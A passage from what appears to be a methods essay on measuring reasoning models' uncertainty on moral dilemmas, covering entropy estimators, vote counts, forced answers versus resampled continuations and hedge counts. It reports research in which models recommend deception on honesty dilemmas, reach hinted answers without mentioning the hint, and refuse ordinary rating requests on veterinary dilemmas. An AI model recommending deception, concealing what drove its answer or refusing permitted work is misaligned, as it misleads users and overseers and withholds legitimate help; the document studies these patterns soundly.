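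Stronger corrections exist for questions with an unknown number of possible answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual ten samples underestimate a model's entropy on question-answering tasks. They reduced the error by estimating how many kinds of answer the sample had missed, as ecologists do to estimate the number of unseen species. Such corrections suit free-text verdicts but can mislead on a forced choice, because they reserve probability for verdicts that don't exist. For nine traces that choose telling and one that chooses withholding, the uncorrected entropy is 0.47 bits, Miller–Madow gives 0.54, and the Chao–Shen estimator, a standard correction for unseen categories, gives 0.76.

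### Counting verdicts or averaging probabilities

If the model exposes token probabilities, each trace supplies a probability for telling as well as a verdict. The researcher can then count the verdicts or average the probabilities:

- Counting: (1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ = tell]
- Averaging: (1/N) Σ P(tell | q, cᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the verdict of trace cᵢ, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both formulas give the right answer on average. Averaging is an instance of what statisticians call Rao–Blackwellization, which keeps the expected value and lowers the variance (*Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (2018) gives the standard result). If p is the overall probability of telling, the variance of the count is p(1 − p)/N, and p(1 − p) splits into two parts:

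p(1 − p) = Var[ P(tell | q, c) ] + E[ P(tell | q, c) · (1 − P(tell | q, c)) ]

The variance term measures the spread between traces. The expectation term measures the randomness of drawing one letter after a finished trace, and averaging removes it.

Averaging the final probabilities helps a lot for one of the invented models from the previous section and very little for another. If all ten traces end at 0.60 for telling, averaging gives the exact answer from a single trace, while a count of 100 verdicts is still uncertain by about ten points either way. If six traces end at 0.99 for telling and four at 0.99 for withholding, p(1 − p) is 0.240 and averaging removes only 0.010 of it, so averaging 100 traces is about as precise as counting 104. The gain shrinks as traces end closer to 0 or 1, so for most reasoning models the probabilities aren't worth the trouble of getting.

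*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) warns that this kind of averaging can raise the variance in some specially constructed models, but the identity above rules that out when the traces are independent. An alternative is to weight each trace's vote by the probability the model assigns to its output, but *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (2023) reports that a plain count generally did better on questions with known answers. Sampling already draws the more probable traces more often, so weighting by probability counts that probability twice.

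### Whether the certainty is real

There is a serious case for taking the 99% at the end of a trace at face value. People are often unsure about a hard choice until they think it through, and nobody treats their earlier doubt as their real state of mind. A model that is unsure what 47 × 83 is can resolve its doubt by doing the multiplication and getting 3,901. It might resolve its doubt about the nurse's case in the same way, by working out that the patient's direct question outweighs the family's request.

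This argument can be tested by sampling fresh traces. Every prompt includes the patient's question and the family's request, so any decisive reason should be available to every trace. If the reasons settle the matter, the between-trace spread should be close to zero. If a hundred traces split 65 to 35, the 99% at the end of each one mostly reflects the line of argument that trace happened to follow.

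In the nurse's case, it may well be true that both verdicts are reasonable and that each trace is a real decision between them. The 99% then measures how firm one decision is. A user who wants to know how easily the model could have advised the opposite still needs the count of verdicts across traces.

Agreement between traces is weaker evidence than disagreement, because traces can agree for bad reasons. In Yu and colleagues' mathematics tests, all eight sampled answers agreed in 7,485 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 243 of them. On moral questions, the agreement may come from habit. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models reasoned in nearly the same way across six dilemmas. On a scale of stages of moral reasoning, they averaged 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food. Yuan and colleagues found that on honesty dilemmas, models reach a decision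 long before they finish reasoning, so much of the trace may come too late to affect the decision.

Comparing the verdict counts with the model's verdicts without reasoning helps a little. If a model splits 80/20 without a trace and then gives the same verdict in a hundred traces, reasoning has changed its verdicts, whether or not the reasons were good. A model that was already unanimous without a trace had no uncertainty for reasoning to resolve. The 21 of 100 scenarios on which Madur's five models disagreed without thinking would be a natural place to run this test.

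### Scores built on repeated verdicts

The best-known use of repeated sampling is self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer becomes the final one. That answer's share of the votes serves as a measure of confidence. In mathematics, the share helps predict whether the answer is right, but on a dilemma it is just the larger number in the verdict distribution. Keeping only the most common verdict discards the uncertainty.

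Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used a majority vote on subjective questions, most of them moral. They asked four models, including o3, each of 300 questions five times and took the most common answer as the model's stance. They then dropped every question on which any model's stance changed under paraphrase, which left 145. This suited their aim of testing how models argue for and against a stable view. The method would fail as a measure of uncertainty because it removes the questions on which models' stances vary. For a model that splits 70/30, a majority vote over five runs would also pick the less common answer 16% of the time.

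Li and colleagues keep the whole distribution. ABHBench is a benchmark based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the model plays an android whose orders can conflict with human safety or its own survival. Its certainty score for a choice is:

certainty = 1 − H / log₂(number of options)

The score is 0 when the model picks every option equally often and 1 when it always picks the same one. A 65/35 split scores 0.07 and a 90/10 split scores 0.53. For each two-way choice, the researchers drew 118 responses, half with the options in each order. They kept the model's memory of the story fixed while sampling, because a different memory would amount to a different prompt.

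Average certainty across all choices was 0.636 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, 0.787 for o3, and 0.931 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 without thinking and 0.885 with it. Random choice scored 0.005. In one scene, o3-mini pushed an attacker 51.7% of the time, and in its written reasons it argued for pushing on one run and for enduring the attack on another.

In another scene, o3-mini took a gun 64.4% of the time when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second. Pooling the two orders gives an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, while the two orders average 0.95 bits separately, so option order accounts for only a small part of the spread. A model that split about 93/7 on every choice would get the same average score as o3-mini, 0.636, but o3-mini made 39% of its moral choices the same way every time and was close to a coin-flip on others.

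Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models show greater uncertainty than models without reasoning. Temperature confounds the comparison, though, because they sampled at 0.3 except for reasoning models that don't let users set the temperature. If a model answers with a single letter and splits 65/35 at temperature 1, it splits about 89/11 at 0.3, and its certainty score rises from 0.07 to 0.49. The models in ABHBench wrote out reasons before choosing, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but the lower temperature probably raised the certainty scores of the models without reasoning.

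*Beyond Sycophancy* measures seven of its eight models by reading the probability of each point on a seven-point scale from the first token. Those probabilities aren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the researchers estimated its distribution from 20 responses at temperature 1. For a model that answers immediately, both methods estimate the same distribution. However, a scale point with a 5% probability will be missing from a set of 20 responses more than a third of the time.

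### Asking again after one trace

TrAC, the method of Yu and colleagues, is designed to get the benefit of repeated sampling from a single full trace. After the trace ends, the program appends the marker that closes the thinking and the words "The final answer is", and the model completes a short answer by greedy decoding. The program compares this answer with the original one and records how probable its tokens were. It also summarises how uncertain the model was about each token along the trace. A logistic regression turns these features into a score for how likely the answer is to be correct.

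On five mathematics benchmarks, the original and repeated answers matched for 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones. The full score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.878 for the vote share of eight samples. It took 1.02 times as long as a single run, while eight samples took 2.39 times. It also helped with the unanimous errors, where the vote share is always the same and so can't rank answers.

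Little of this would carry over to dilemmas, because the regression's weights were fitted to answers marked correct or incorrect, and no one can mark the nurse's verdicts that way. Yu and colleagues report that even on science and reasoning questions, which do have answers, a version trained on mathematics did worse than the best competing method. When they trained the re-asking part directly on those questions, it averaged 0.685, compared with 0.791 for eight votes.

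The larger problem is that asking again after the same trace, like redrawing only the answer letter, doesn't measure how much verdicts vary between traces. In mathematics, a mismatch between the trace and the answer can reveal a slip. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a trace that derives x = 10, after which the model reports 8, an intermediate value. The moral equivalent would be a trace that argues for telling and then picks the letter for withholding. Such errors are worth catching, but they have little to do with moral uncertainty.

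A researcher could retrain the regression to predict whether a new trace would give the same verdict. This would need no answer key, though training would still require many sampled traces. Yu and colleagues did not test this approach.

### Where the count goes wrong

Refusals can distort the count unnoticed. Suppose a hundred traces on the nurse's case produce 52 verdicts for telling, 28 for withholding and 20 refusals. Dropping the refusals gives a 65/35 split with 0.93 bits of entropy, the same as for a model that always answered and split 65/35. Counting refusals as a third outcome gives 1.47 bits, and raises the maximum from 1 bit to 1.58. It is clearest to report the refusal rate and the split among the answers separately. Li and colleagues asked the model again whenever they couldn't parse a choice, so their scores leave out any refusals that occurred.

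The refusal rate can also change with the setting being studied. In Huang's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 rating requests about two veterinary dilemmas when thinking was off or at low effort, and none when it had a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens. It also began refusing the same dilemmas between one round of data collection and the next. Dropping refusals may therefore leave different sets of questions for reasoning on and off, and a model's behavior may change between traces sampled weeks apart, even under the same name.

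Many services for reasoning models reject any temperature other than 1. This suits the measurement because temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but a provider may apply other sampling settings that the user can't see. *HyPER* (2026) treats temperature, cut-offs on unlikely tokens and the pruning of weak traces as changes to the distribution of traces. The verdict counts therefore reflect both the model and these settings.

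Models sometimes skip reasoning even when asked to reason. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of Huang's calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna used none in 60.5%. Verdicts from these runs measure the model's leaning before reasoning, so the procedure records the reasoning token count for each run.

Finally, a hundred traces may all contain the same argument in different words. The estimate of the verdict distribution is still sound, because it depends only on the traces being independent draws. But the test for real resolution is weaker, because agreement among reworded copies shows only that the model tends to produce that argument. In Huang's rating task, 40% of the repeated cells gave identical answers every time at temperature 1. One check is to note which consideration comes up first in each trace and which one the verdict is based on. If 95 of 100 traces open with the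 patient's right to know and base their verdict on it, the sample is very little evidence of what the model would conclude after weighing the family's side.

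## Stopping a trace part-way and asking for the answer

A hundred fresh traces show how divided a model is on the nurse's case, but not where in the reasoning the division arises. The model may settle on a verdict in the first sentence of some traces, and in others only after weighing the family's request against the patient's question. The count of verdicts would be the same in both cases. To find out when the model settles, researchers stop a trace part-way and measure which verdict it is heading for. The two ways of doing this look alike but can give opposite results.

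### Forced answers and resampled continuations

A forced answer is the verdict a model gives when a researcher cuts its reasoning short:

1. Let the model write a complete trace and split it into steps, usually sentences.
2. Keep the text up to a chosen point, the checkpoint, and discard the rest.
3. Add the marker that closes the thinking, then a fixed phrase such as "The better option is".
4. Read the probability of each option at the next token.

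Resampled continuations begin with the same cut, but the thinking stays open:

1. Send the question and the kept text back to the model as an unfinished trace.
2. Let the model reason on to its own end and give a verdict.
3. Repeat this N times from the same checkpoint and divide each verdict's count by N.

Write c[k] for the first k tokens of a trace, s for the fixed phrase, and r for one possible way of finishing the trace. The forced answer Fₖ and the resampled probability Rₖ of a verdict a are then:

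Fₖ(a) = P(a | q, c[k], end of thinking, s)

Rₖ(a) = Σ P(r | q, c[k]) · P(a | q, c[k], r)

The sum is over every possible ending. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define the distribution Rₖ at every point in a trace. They estimated it from 16 continuations at every sixteenth token.

Before the first token, F₀ is the leaning before reasoning and R₀ is the verdict distribution. After the last token there is nothing left to write, so both give the answer probability given the trace, apart from any effect of the fixed phrase. In between they can part ways, as in this invented trace on the nurse's case:

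| Share of trace written | What the model has just written | Forced: tell | Resampled: tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 20% | The patient asked directly | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 40% | The family's reasons for silence | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 60% | What the patient would lose | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 80% | "So the nurse should tell her" | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100% | A reply to one objection | 0.99 | 0.99 |

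At 40% of the trace, the model has just finished considering the family's side. If it has to answer then, it chooses to withhold. If it can continue, it usually considers what the patient would lose and decides to tell. Real traces can have this structure. Yuan and colleagues found that Gemma, Google's open-weight model, worked through moral dilemmas in a predictable order, listing the pros and cons of honesty and then those of deception. A forced answer in such a trace may partly reflect which list the model has just finished.

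The outcome can also be settled before the model has the answer, in which case a forced answer may disagree with the continuations. For example, a model working out 47 × 83 may have got as far as 47 × 80 = 3,760. A forced answer at that point could well be wrong or unsure, while nearly every continuation adds 141 and arrives at 3,901.

Few users interrupt a model mid-thought, so Rₖ is the better guide to the uncertainty behind ordinary replies. Fₖ describes how the model would answer if it had to stop at that point, and the fixed phrase itself influences the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers throughout *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* and acknowledge that the phrase makes the model commit to an answer it might otherwise have kept considering.

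Forced answers are attractive because each takes only a few tokens. By contrast, sampling 16 continuations at every sixteenth token of a 656-token trace, the median length in Huang's data, takes about 220,000 tokens. That is more than three times as many as a hundred fresh traces would take, and it describes only one trace. Both methods also need a model that accepts a partial trace, which excludes models whose owners hide their reasoning.

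Resampling from inside a text predates reasoning models. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took one greedy answer from GPT-3.5, replaced each token in turn with other probable tokens, and had the model finish each version many times. On one question about an actress, the correct name was the most likely answer until the 34th token, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong name. Some forks occurred at unremarkable points, such as a punctuation mark or the choice between "that" and "who". In the nurse's case, a fork could be the word that decides whether the patient or the family comes first.

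### Why falling entropy proves little

Averaged over the traces a model might write, the resampled probability of a verdict never moves. To see why, split each possible ending r into its next sentence x and the remainder r′. The chance of the whole ending is the chance of x times the chance of r′ once x is in place, so the formula for Rₖ becomes:

Rₖ(a) = Σ P(x | q, c[k]) · [ Σ P(r′ | q, c[k], x) · P(a | q, c[k], x, r′) ]

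The outer sum runs over next sentences and the inner sum over remainders. The part in square brackets is the resampled probability once the model has written x. The current value is therefore the average of the possible next values, weighted by how likely each next sentence is. The same is true at every later sentence, so the sequence of values is a martingale.

Suppose the resampled probability of telling is 0.6, and the model is equally likely to write next about the patient's right to know, which raises the probability to 0.9, or about the family's fears, which lowers it to 0.3. The average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6, as the proof requires.

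When the probability of a verdict is 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the next sentence is equally likely to move that probability to 0.9 or 0.3, the entropy becomes either 0.47 or 0.88 bits, which average 0.68. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy of several different distributions is always lower than the entropy of their average (Jensen's inequality). Expected entropy therefore falls if the next sentence makes any difference to the verdict, and otherwise stays the same. The expected fall here, about 0.3 bits, is the mutual information between that sentence and the verdict. Adding up the expected falls over a whole trace gives the between-trace spread.

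A falling curve is not evidence that reasoning resolves a dilemma, because a model that effectively picked a side at random halfway through and then argued for it would also produce one.

Even in mathematics, a fall in entropy need not bring the model closer to the right answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) explicitly assumes that when a stretch of reasoning lowers the entropy, the probability of the true answer rises on average. Nobody can state this condition for the nurse's case, because it refers to a true answer.

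Entropy can rise in a single trace even when it falls on average. For example, a model might start with a 0.9 probability of telling. It might then have an 80% chance of writing something that makes telling certain and a 20% chance of raising a doubt that lowers the probability to 0.5. The average probability is still 0.9 and expected entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.20 bits, but entropy rises to 1 bit in one trace in five. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, entropy fell at every step in 73.7% of the traces on a pilot set of school arithmetic and in only 27% of those on harder mathematics. Noise probably accounts for some of the rises, since each reading came from five short completions. The size of the total drop did not predict whether the answer was right. If traces end near zero entropy, the total drop is close to the starting entropy.

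The proof has conditions that are easy to break:

- The trace must be a random draw from the model, with the same settings as the continuations. *Entropy trajectory shape* used a temperature of 0.1 for the trace and 0.7 for the completions. Bigelow and colleagues started from a greedy text, as did Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used the same settings for both.
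- The checkpoint must not depend on how the trace ends. "After 200 tokens" is safe. "Halfway through" is not quite, because the halfway point depends on the final length.
- The verdict under study must be fixed in advance. In the example above, 75% of the traces that end in telling pass through 0.9, so their average reading after the next sentence is 0.75 and not 0.6. Anyone who plots the probability of whichever verdict each trace ended with will see it climb, whatever the model is doing.

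Forced answers have no such guarantee. Closing the thinking puts the model in a context it would not have reached on its own at that point, so one forced answer need not match the average of the next ones. Their entropy can rise on average, and their mean can drift. Wang and colleagues found that entropy fell after the closing marker on mathematics problems, but this was a finding about their models and could have come out differently.

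Leanings read from the text drift as well. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had GPT-4o score the belief expressed at each step of a model's reasoning from 0 to 1, then regressed the change in belief on its current level:

change in belief = β₁ · current belief + β₀ + error

A positive β₁ means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. It was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought set-ups. β₁ averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on opinions posted to the forum r/ChangeMyView. At 0.103, a belief of 0.8 gains about 0.03 more per step than a belief of 0.5. He et al. call this belief entrenchment and treat it as a failure of rational updating. That is a fair reading of expressed beliefs, but resampled probabilities from the same traces would give a slope of zero however badly the model reasoned, so even the coin-tossing model would pass the test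 if the researcher used resampling.

### Describing the path

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues describe a trajectory with several numbers:

- Switches: how many times the leading verdict changes from one checkpoint to the next.
- Path length: the total distance the probabilities travel. With two verdicts, it is the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of telling.
- Directness: the distance from the first reading to the last, divided by the path length. It is 1 for a trace that never doubles back.
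- Time to commitment: the first checkpoint from which one verdict stays at or above a threshold until the end, as a share of the trace. Their main threshold is 0.8.

The forced answers make the invented trace look more changeable than it is, and then settled too early. The forced column has two switches, a path length of 1.39 and a directness of 0.14, while the resampled column has no switches, a path length of 0.54 and a directness of 0.63. The commitment point is 80% of the way through in the resampled column but 60% in the forced column, when a quarter of the continuations would still have ended in withholding.

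A trace that ends at 0.60 for telling never commits, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave such traces out when they average time to commitment. On a hard dilemma these are the most undecided traces, so the share that never commit should be reported beside the average.

Noise inflates path length. If a trace's true probability never left 0.65, estimates from 16 continuations would still bounce around it, and 41 steps of bouncing would add up to a path length of about 5.5. The squared version of path length allows a check. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), a study of how people update their beliefs, uses a result that holds for any martingale:

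expected Σ (Rₖ₊₁ − Rₖ)² = expected fall in R(1 − R)

In the example where R moves from 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.3, the squared move is 0.09 either way, and R(1 − R) falls from 0.24 to an average of 0.15, a drop of 0.09 as well. For a model that starts at 0.65, the squared moves over the whole trace can't add up to more than 0.23 on average, however long the trace is.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives the noise added at each step as twice the variance of one estimate. With 16 continuations and an estimate near 0.65, that is 0.028 per step, so after eight steps the noise is as large as the maximum possible real movement. Using fewer checkpoints with more continuations at each helps, as does subtracting an estimate of the noise, p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1), for each of the two readings in a step.

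A single trace is also weak evidence about a model. Across 16 open-weight models and four sets of mathematics and science questions, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that every measure varied more between traces from the same model on the same task than between models or between tasks.

### Honesty dilemmas, sentence by sentence

Yuan and colleagues applied forced answers to moral dilemmas similar to the nurse's. Each dilemma in their dataset, DoubleBind, offers an honest option and a deceptive one, and attaches a cost to the honest one. In one scenario, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and that person would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by admitting this. They also filtered an existing dataset, DailyDilemmas, for choices between honesty and deception, and added costs in the same way.

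They read the probabilities of the two option letters in two conditions. In the first, which they call token forcing, the model answered immediately. In the second, it first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or until it stopped on its own. The main models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, reasoned in response to an instruction in the prompt and had no special training for it.

Without reasoning, the honest option was the more probable one about 80% of the time. Reasoning raised its probability in most cases, and more sentences of reasoning generally raised it further. Gemini 3 Flash, which does have such training, also became more honest with reasoning, but setting its effort to low, medium or high made almost no difference. The scenarios that reasoning turned from deception to honesty were mostly different for each model, and on average two models shared only 17% of the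 scenarios that either of them turned.

Only forced answers can show a drift like this rise. The resampled probability would have reflected the greater honesty before the model began reasoning. For the nurse's case, the rise suggests that a model's immediate leaning may understate how often it ends up recommending that the nurse tell the truth. The effect could be weaker there, because the lie in the DoubleBind example serves the person telling it, while the nurse would be lying for the family's sake.

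To find out when the answer changes, Yuan and colleagues forced an answer at every sentence boundary. They used only scenarios where the immediate answer and the answer after reasoning differed, with equal numbers changing in each direction. Stretches of consecutive honest answers were longer than stretches of deceptive ones, and traces that ended in deception switched between honest and deceptive answers more often. In many cases the answer had already changed before the first sentence, when the prompt had asked for reasoning but the model had not yet produced any. Comparing answers with and without reasoning therefore requires a third measurement, with the request to reason and an empty trace, to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the reasoning text.

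These curves leave out scenarios in which the answer never changed, which may well be the majority, so they show how models' answers change but not how often.

Yuan and colleagues argue that deception is a less stable state than honesty. They drew five traces per scenario at temperature 1 and grouped them by the first trace's recommendation. The other four traces contradicted the first far more often when it recommended deception than when it recommended honesty. Rewording the scenario, or adding small random noise to the model's activations while it wrote, also reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones.

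A skewed verdict distribution would by itself explain much of the difference in how often deceptive and honest recommendations reverse. If a model recommends honesty in 80% of its traces on some scenario, a fresh trace will reverse a deceptive first recommendation 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time. The more direct test of stability was to move gradually from the internal state at the end of one trace to that of another with the same verdict and check whether the verdict held. In Gemma 3 12B, it held on all 192 paths between honest traces and on 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. In Qwen3 4B, it held on every path of both kinds, so whether deceptive verdicts are less stable depends on the model.

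Yuan and colleagues also tested whether a reader could predict the verdict from the reasoning. They took Gemma 3 27B traces, half ending in an honest verdict and half in a deceptive one, cut them just before the decision became explicit, and had Gemini 3 Flash guess the verdict under three prompts. It identified about 97% of the honest traces and about 53% of the deceptive ones. One deceptive trace, about a babysitter who has secretly given meat to a vegetarian family's child, lists the pros and cons of each option at length and then ends with a recommendation to lie.

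The raters did better than random guessing, although the 53% looks like chance. They labelled only about 3% of the honest traces deceptive, so when they did predict deception they were right roughly 95% of the time. Most of their errors came from mistaking deceptive traces for honest ones, which they did about half the time. In a repeat on three models, where raters saw the first 1,000 words even if these gave the decision away, they identified 70% to 81% of the deceptive traces and at least 93% of the honest ones. So a trace on the nurse's case might read as balanced or as leaning towards telling, and still be very likely to end in withholding.

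### Where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues looked for the point at which three reasoning models commit to an answer on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They forced an answer after every sentence of the trace and recorded the probability of the full trace's final answer. The sentence with the largest rise in that probability marks what they call the commitment boundary.

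Even a random sequence has a largest rise, so its size has to be judged relative to the other rises. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest across 3,119 traces. Most readings were near either the level without reasoning or the final level. Gemma 4 usually reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the models often rechecked and hedged, with little effect on the forced answer.

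To test whether the text before the boundary mattered more than the text after it, they altered a fifth of the numbers in one part or the other. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary, and in 95% when they came after. The comparison isn't quite even, because the first condition also removed everything after the boundary, where the model might have caught the errors.

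The way traces were selected matters more for anyone planning to use this method on dilemmas. The study kept a trace only if the model got the question wrong without reasoning and if reasoning raised the probability of its final answer by at least 0.5. A model that leans 80/20 towards one option before reasoning and ends at 0.99 would gain only 0.19, so the filter would drop the trace. It would also drop the trace if the probability wavered and ended at 0.60. The sharp boundary therefore describes questions that reasoning decisively solves, and nobody knows how many contested dilemmas behave that way.

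A sharp rise in the accuracy of forced answers doesn't show that the outcome was open until then, either. On a problem the model nearly always solves, the probability that a resampled continuation reaches the correct answer would be close to 1 from the first token, while forced-answer accuracy would jump when the solution appears in the trace.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling instead in *Thought Branches* and found a more gradual build-up. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked traces that ended on that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and drew 100 continuations from each opening. The share of continuations reaching the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Selecting traces by their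 final answer partly explains why the share rose, but not why it rose gradually. A moral verdict may build up in the same way, through many small choices about what to mention.

In Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the question was how often reasoning changes the forced answer at all. For Qwen3-4B the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The share varies enormously with the task:

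| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changes, raw | Answer never changes, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Numeric answers | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% |

Smoothing accepts a new answer only after it has held for several consecutive sentences, which removes brief flips. The headline figure seems to rest on the smoothed data. Weighted by the number of queries in each task, the smoothed data imply changes in 31% of queries and the raw data in 37%. Tool choice, where almost nothing changes, lowers the average. Esakkiraja and colleagues also used probes to detect tool decisions before any reasoning. Excluding tool choice, reasoning changed the smoothed answer in roughly two out of five queries.

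On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B changed its answer an average of 3.59 times per trace before smoothing removed brief flips and 0.61 times after. Datta and colleagues treat these flips as noise, which makes sense for stopping generation early to save tokens. On a moral dilemma, though, flips may reflect the uncertainty being measured. If a model's probability of telling hovers between 0.49 and 0.51, its answer will switch repeatedly, and smoothing would hide this. Recording the probabilities avoids the problem, because a move from 0.51 to 0.49 then counts as a change of 0.02 rather than a reversal.

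### Which reading to report

If a study can report only one number, the resampled probability before the first token is the best choice. It is the share of fresh traces that reach a given verdict, so it doesn't require stopping a trace part-way, and it includes all the uncertainty that the later measurements divide up. Forcing an answer at the same point takes little compute and is worth adding as a baseline, but it doesn't replace resampling, because the model's answer can drift as it reasons.

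In practice, the reading just before commitment mostly reflects how the researcher defined commitment, even though it seems to capture the model's last real doubt. With a threshold of 0.8, the winning verdict is nearly always below 0.8 at the last checkpoint before commitment, whatever the model or dilemma. Forced answers have the same problem. In the gpt-oss-20b results, readings before the jump clustered near the level without reasoning, so this reading would largely repeat the baseline. Researchers can also identify it only in hindsight, because they can't tell that a model has committed until the rest of the trace shows no reversal.

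Pooling the answers from every checkpoint has a different fault, which is that the later cuts already contain most of the trace's own argument. Hammoud and colleagues let the model finish once from each cut in a trace and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 13 percentage points. For the invented trace in the first table, pooling the resampled readings gives 0.78 for telling, while the verdict distribution gives 0.65.

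The whole entropy curve is the most informative option, as long as it covers many traces. The curve is guaranteed to fall, but it can fall early or late. If 0.8 of the model's 0.93 bits of entropy disappear within the first fifty tokens, the verdict on the nurse depends mainly on how the trace happens to open. If the entropy stays high until late in the trace, the model is still responding to arguments as it writes them.

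Macar and colleagues' work on job applications suggests a way to get such a curve with less computation. They chose yes/no interview decisions on which Qwen3-8B was divided, answering "yes" 46% of the time on average. They wrote 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. For the nurse's case, a researcher could draw a hundred traces, cut each one after 150, 300 and 450 tokens, and let the model finish once from each cut. Because the original ending is also a random continuation from the cut, the share of traces whose new verdict differs from the original estimates the average of 2Rₖ(1 − Rₖ). Like entropy, this measure of spread never rises on average as the trace continues.

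For a model that splits 65/35, this share starts at 0.455, the chance that two fresh traces disagree. If it is still 0.40 after 300 tokens, most of the uncertainty remains after that much reasoning. With traces of about 656 tokens, the whole procedure takes around 170,000 tokens, fewer than the 220,000 that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' settings would require for a single trace.

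## Reading doubt from the text of the trace

Finding where a verdict forms can take 170,000 tokens of resampling, while reading an existing trace takes almost no compute. The text often looks like direct evidence of doubt, as when a model writes "perhaps", goes back over a point or argues both sides of the nurse's case. Researchers have turned these signs into scores that need only one trace, and most of the scores need no token probabilities. However, most tests of these scores used questions with a correct answer.

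### Hedges and checks

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count two kinds of phrase in a trace. Hedges express doubt ("possibly", "maybe", "probably"), and verification phrases suggest that the model is testing its answer ("check", "recheck", "reassess"). To build the lists, they asked four models for such words and kept those that most models named. They then searched 90 traces from each model under test for other phrases close in meaning to either list. The score is the hedge-to-verify ratio:

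HVR = hedges / (verification phrases + 1)

A trace with no hedges scores 0, and a higher score means more doubt that the model has not followed up with checks.

The tests of the ratio covered seven reasoning models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, on graduate-level science, general reasoning and academic subjects. Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those gave the right answer, compared with about 80% of all traces. The ratio separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.751, slightly better than the 0.741 for the entropy of ten sampled answers.

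However, a trace without hedges doesn't mean that the question has only one defensible answer. Pandey and colleagues audited the 54 hedge-free traces that the answer key marked wrong. In 16 of them, they judged that a reasonable expert could defend both the model's answer and the official one. These questions are the closest thing in the data to contested dilemmas, and the models answered them without a single hedge. (The audit covered only the apparent errors, so it can't show how common such cases are.)

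The share of hedge-free traces also depends heavily on the model. It was 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Qwen3-4B and under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the difference arises because Claude and Gemini return a summary of the trace, while Qwen returns the full text. A hedge count therefore can't show which of two models is more uncertain about the nurse case.

The one test on moral questions points in the opposite direction on verification. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 traces from Claude, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A judge model marked 45.8% of the traces as rechecking the conclusion, reconsidering a first leaning or weighing another interpretation. The researchers put each dispute to the models in three prompt formats. The verdict stayed the same across formats 37.9% of the time when the traces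 showed this behaviour in all three, compared with 76.2% when they showed it in none.

The hedge-to-verify ratio counts verification words against doubt, but here they accompany verdicts that are easy to overturn. Both findings can hold, because a check can confirm the answer to a science question, whereas reconsidering the nurse's case mostly brings back the arguments for the other side. Applying the ratio unchanged to dilemmas would probably lower the doubt scores of traces that deserve high ones. Pandey and colleagues asked for words about concrete testing and excluded mere reconsideration, but "reassess" and "reevaluate" still ended up on the verification list.

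The moral result is also limited because it measures stability across prompt formats, not across fresh traces from one prompt. The correlation between rechecking and agreement was −0.27, so rechecking accounts for only about 7% of the variation in agreement. This can help sort a large set of dilemmas by how likely the answers are to split, but it is far too weak to score a single case such as the nurse's.

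Hedges can also come after the model has settled. Scalena and colleagues found that in mathematics and science traces, sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after the commitment boundary as before it. A "wait" late in a trace may therefore be a stylistic habit with no bearing on the verdict.

### Length

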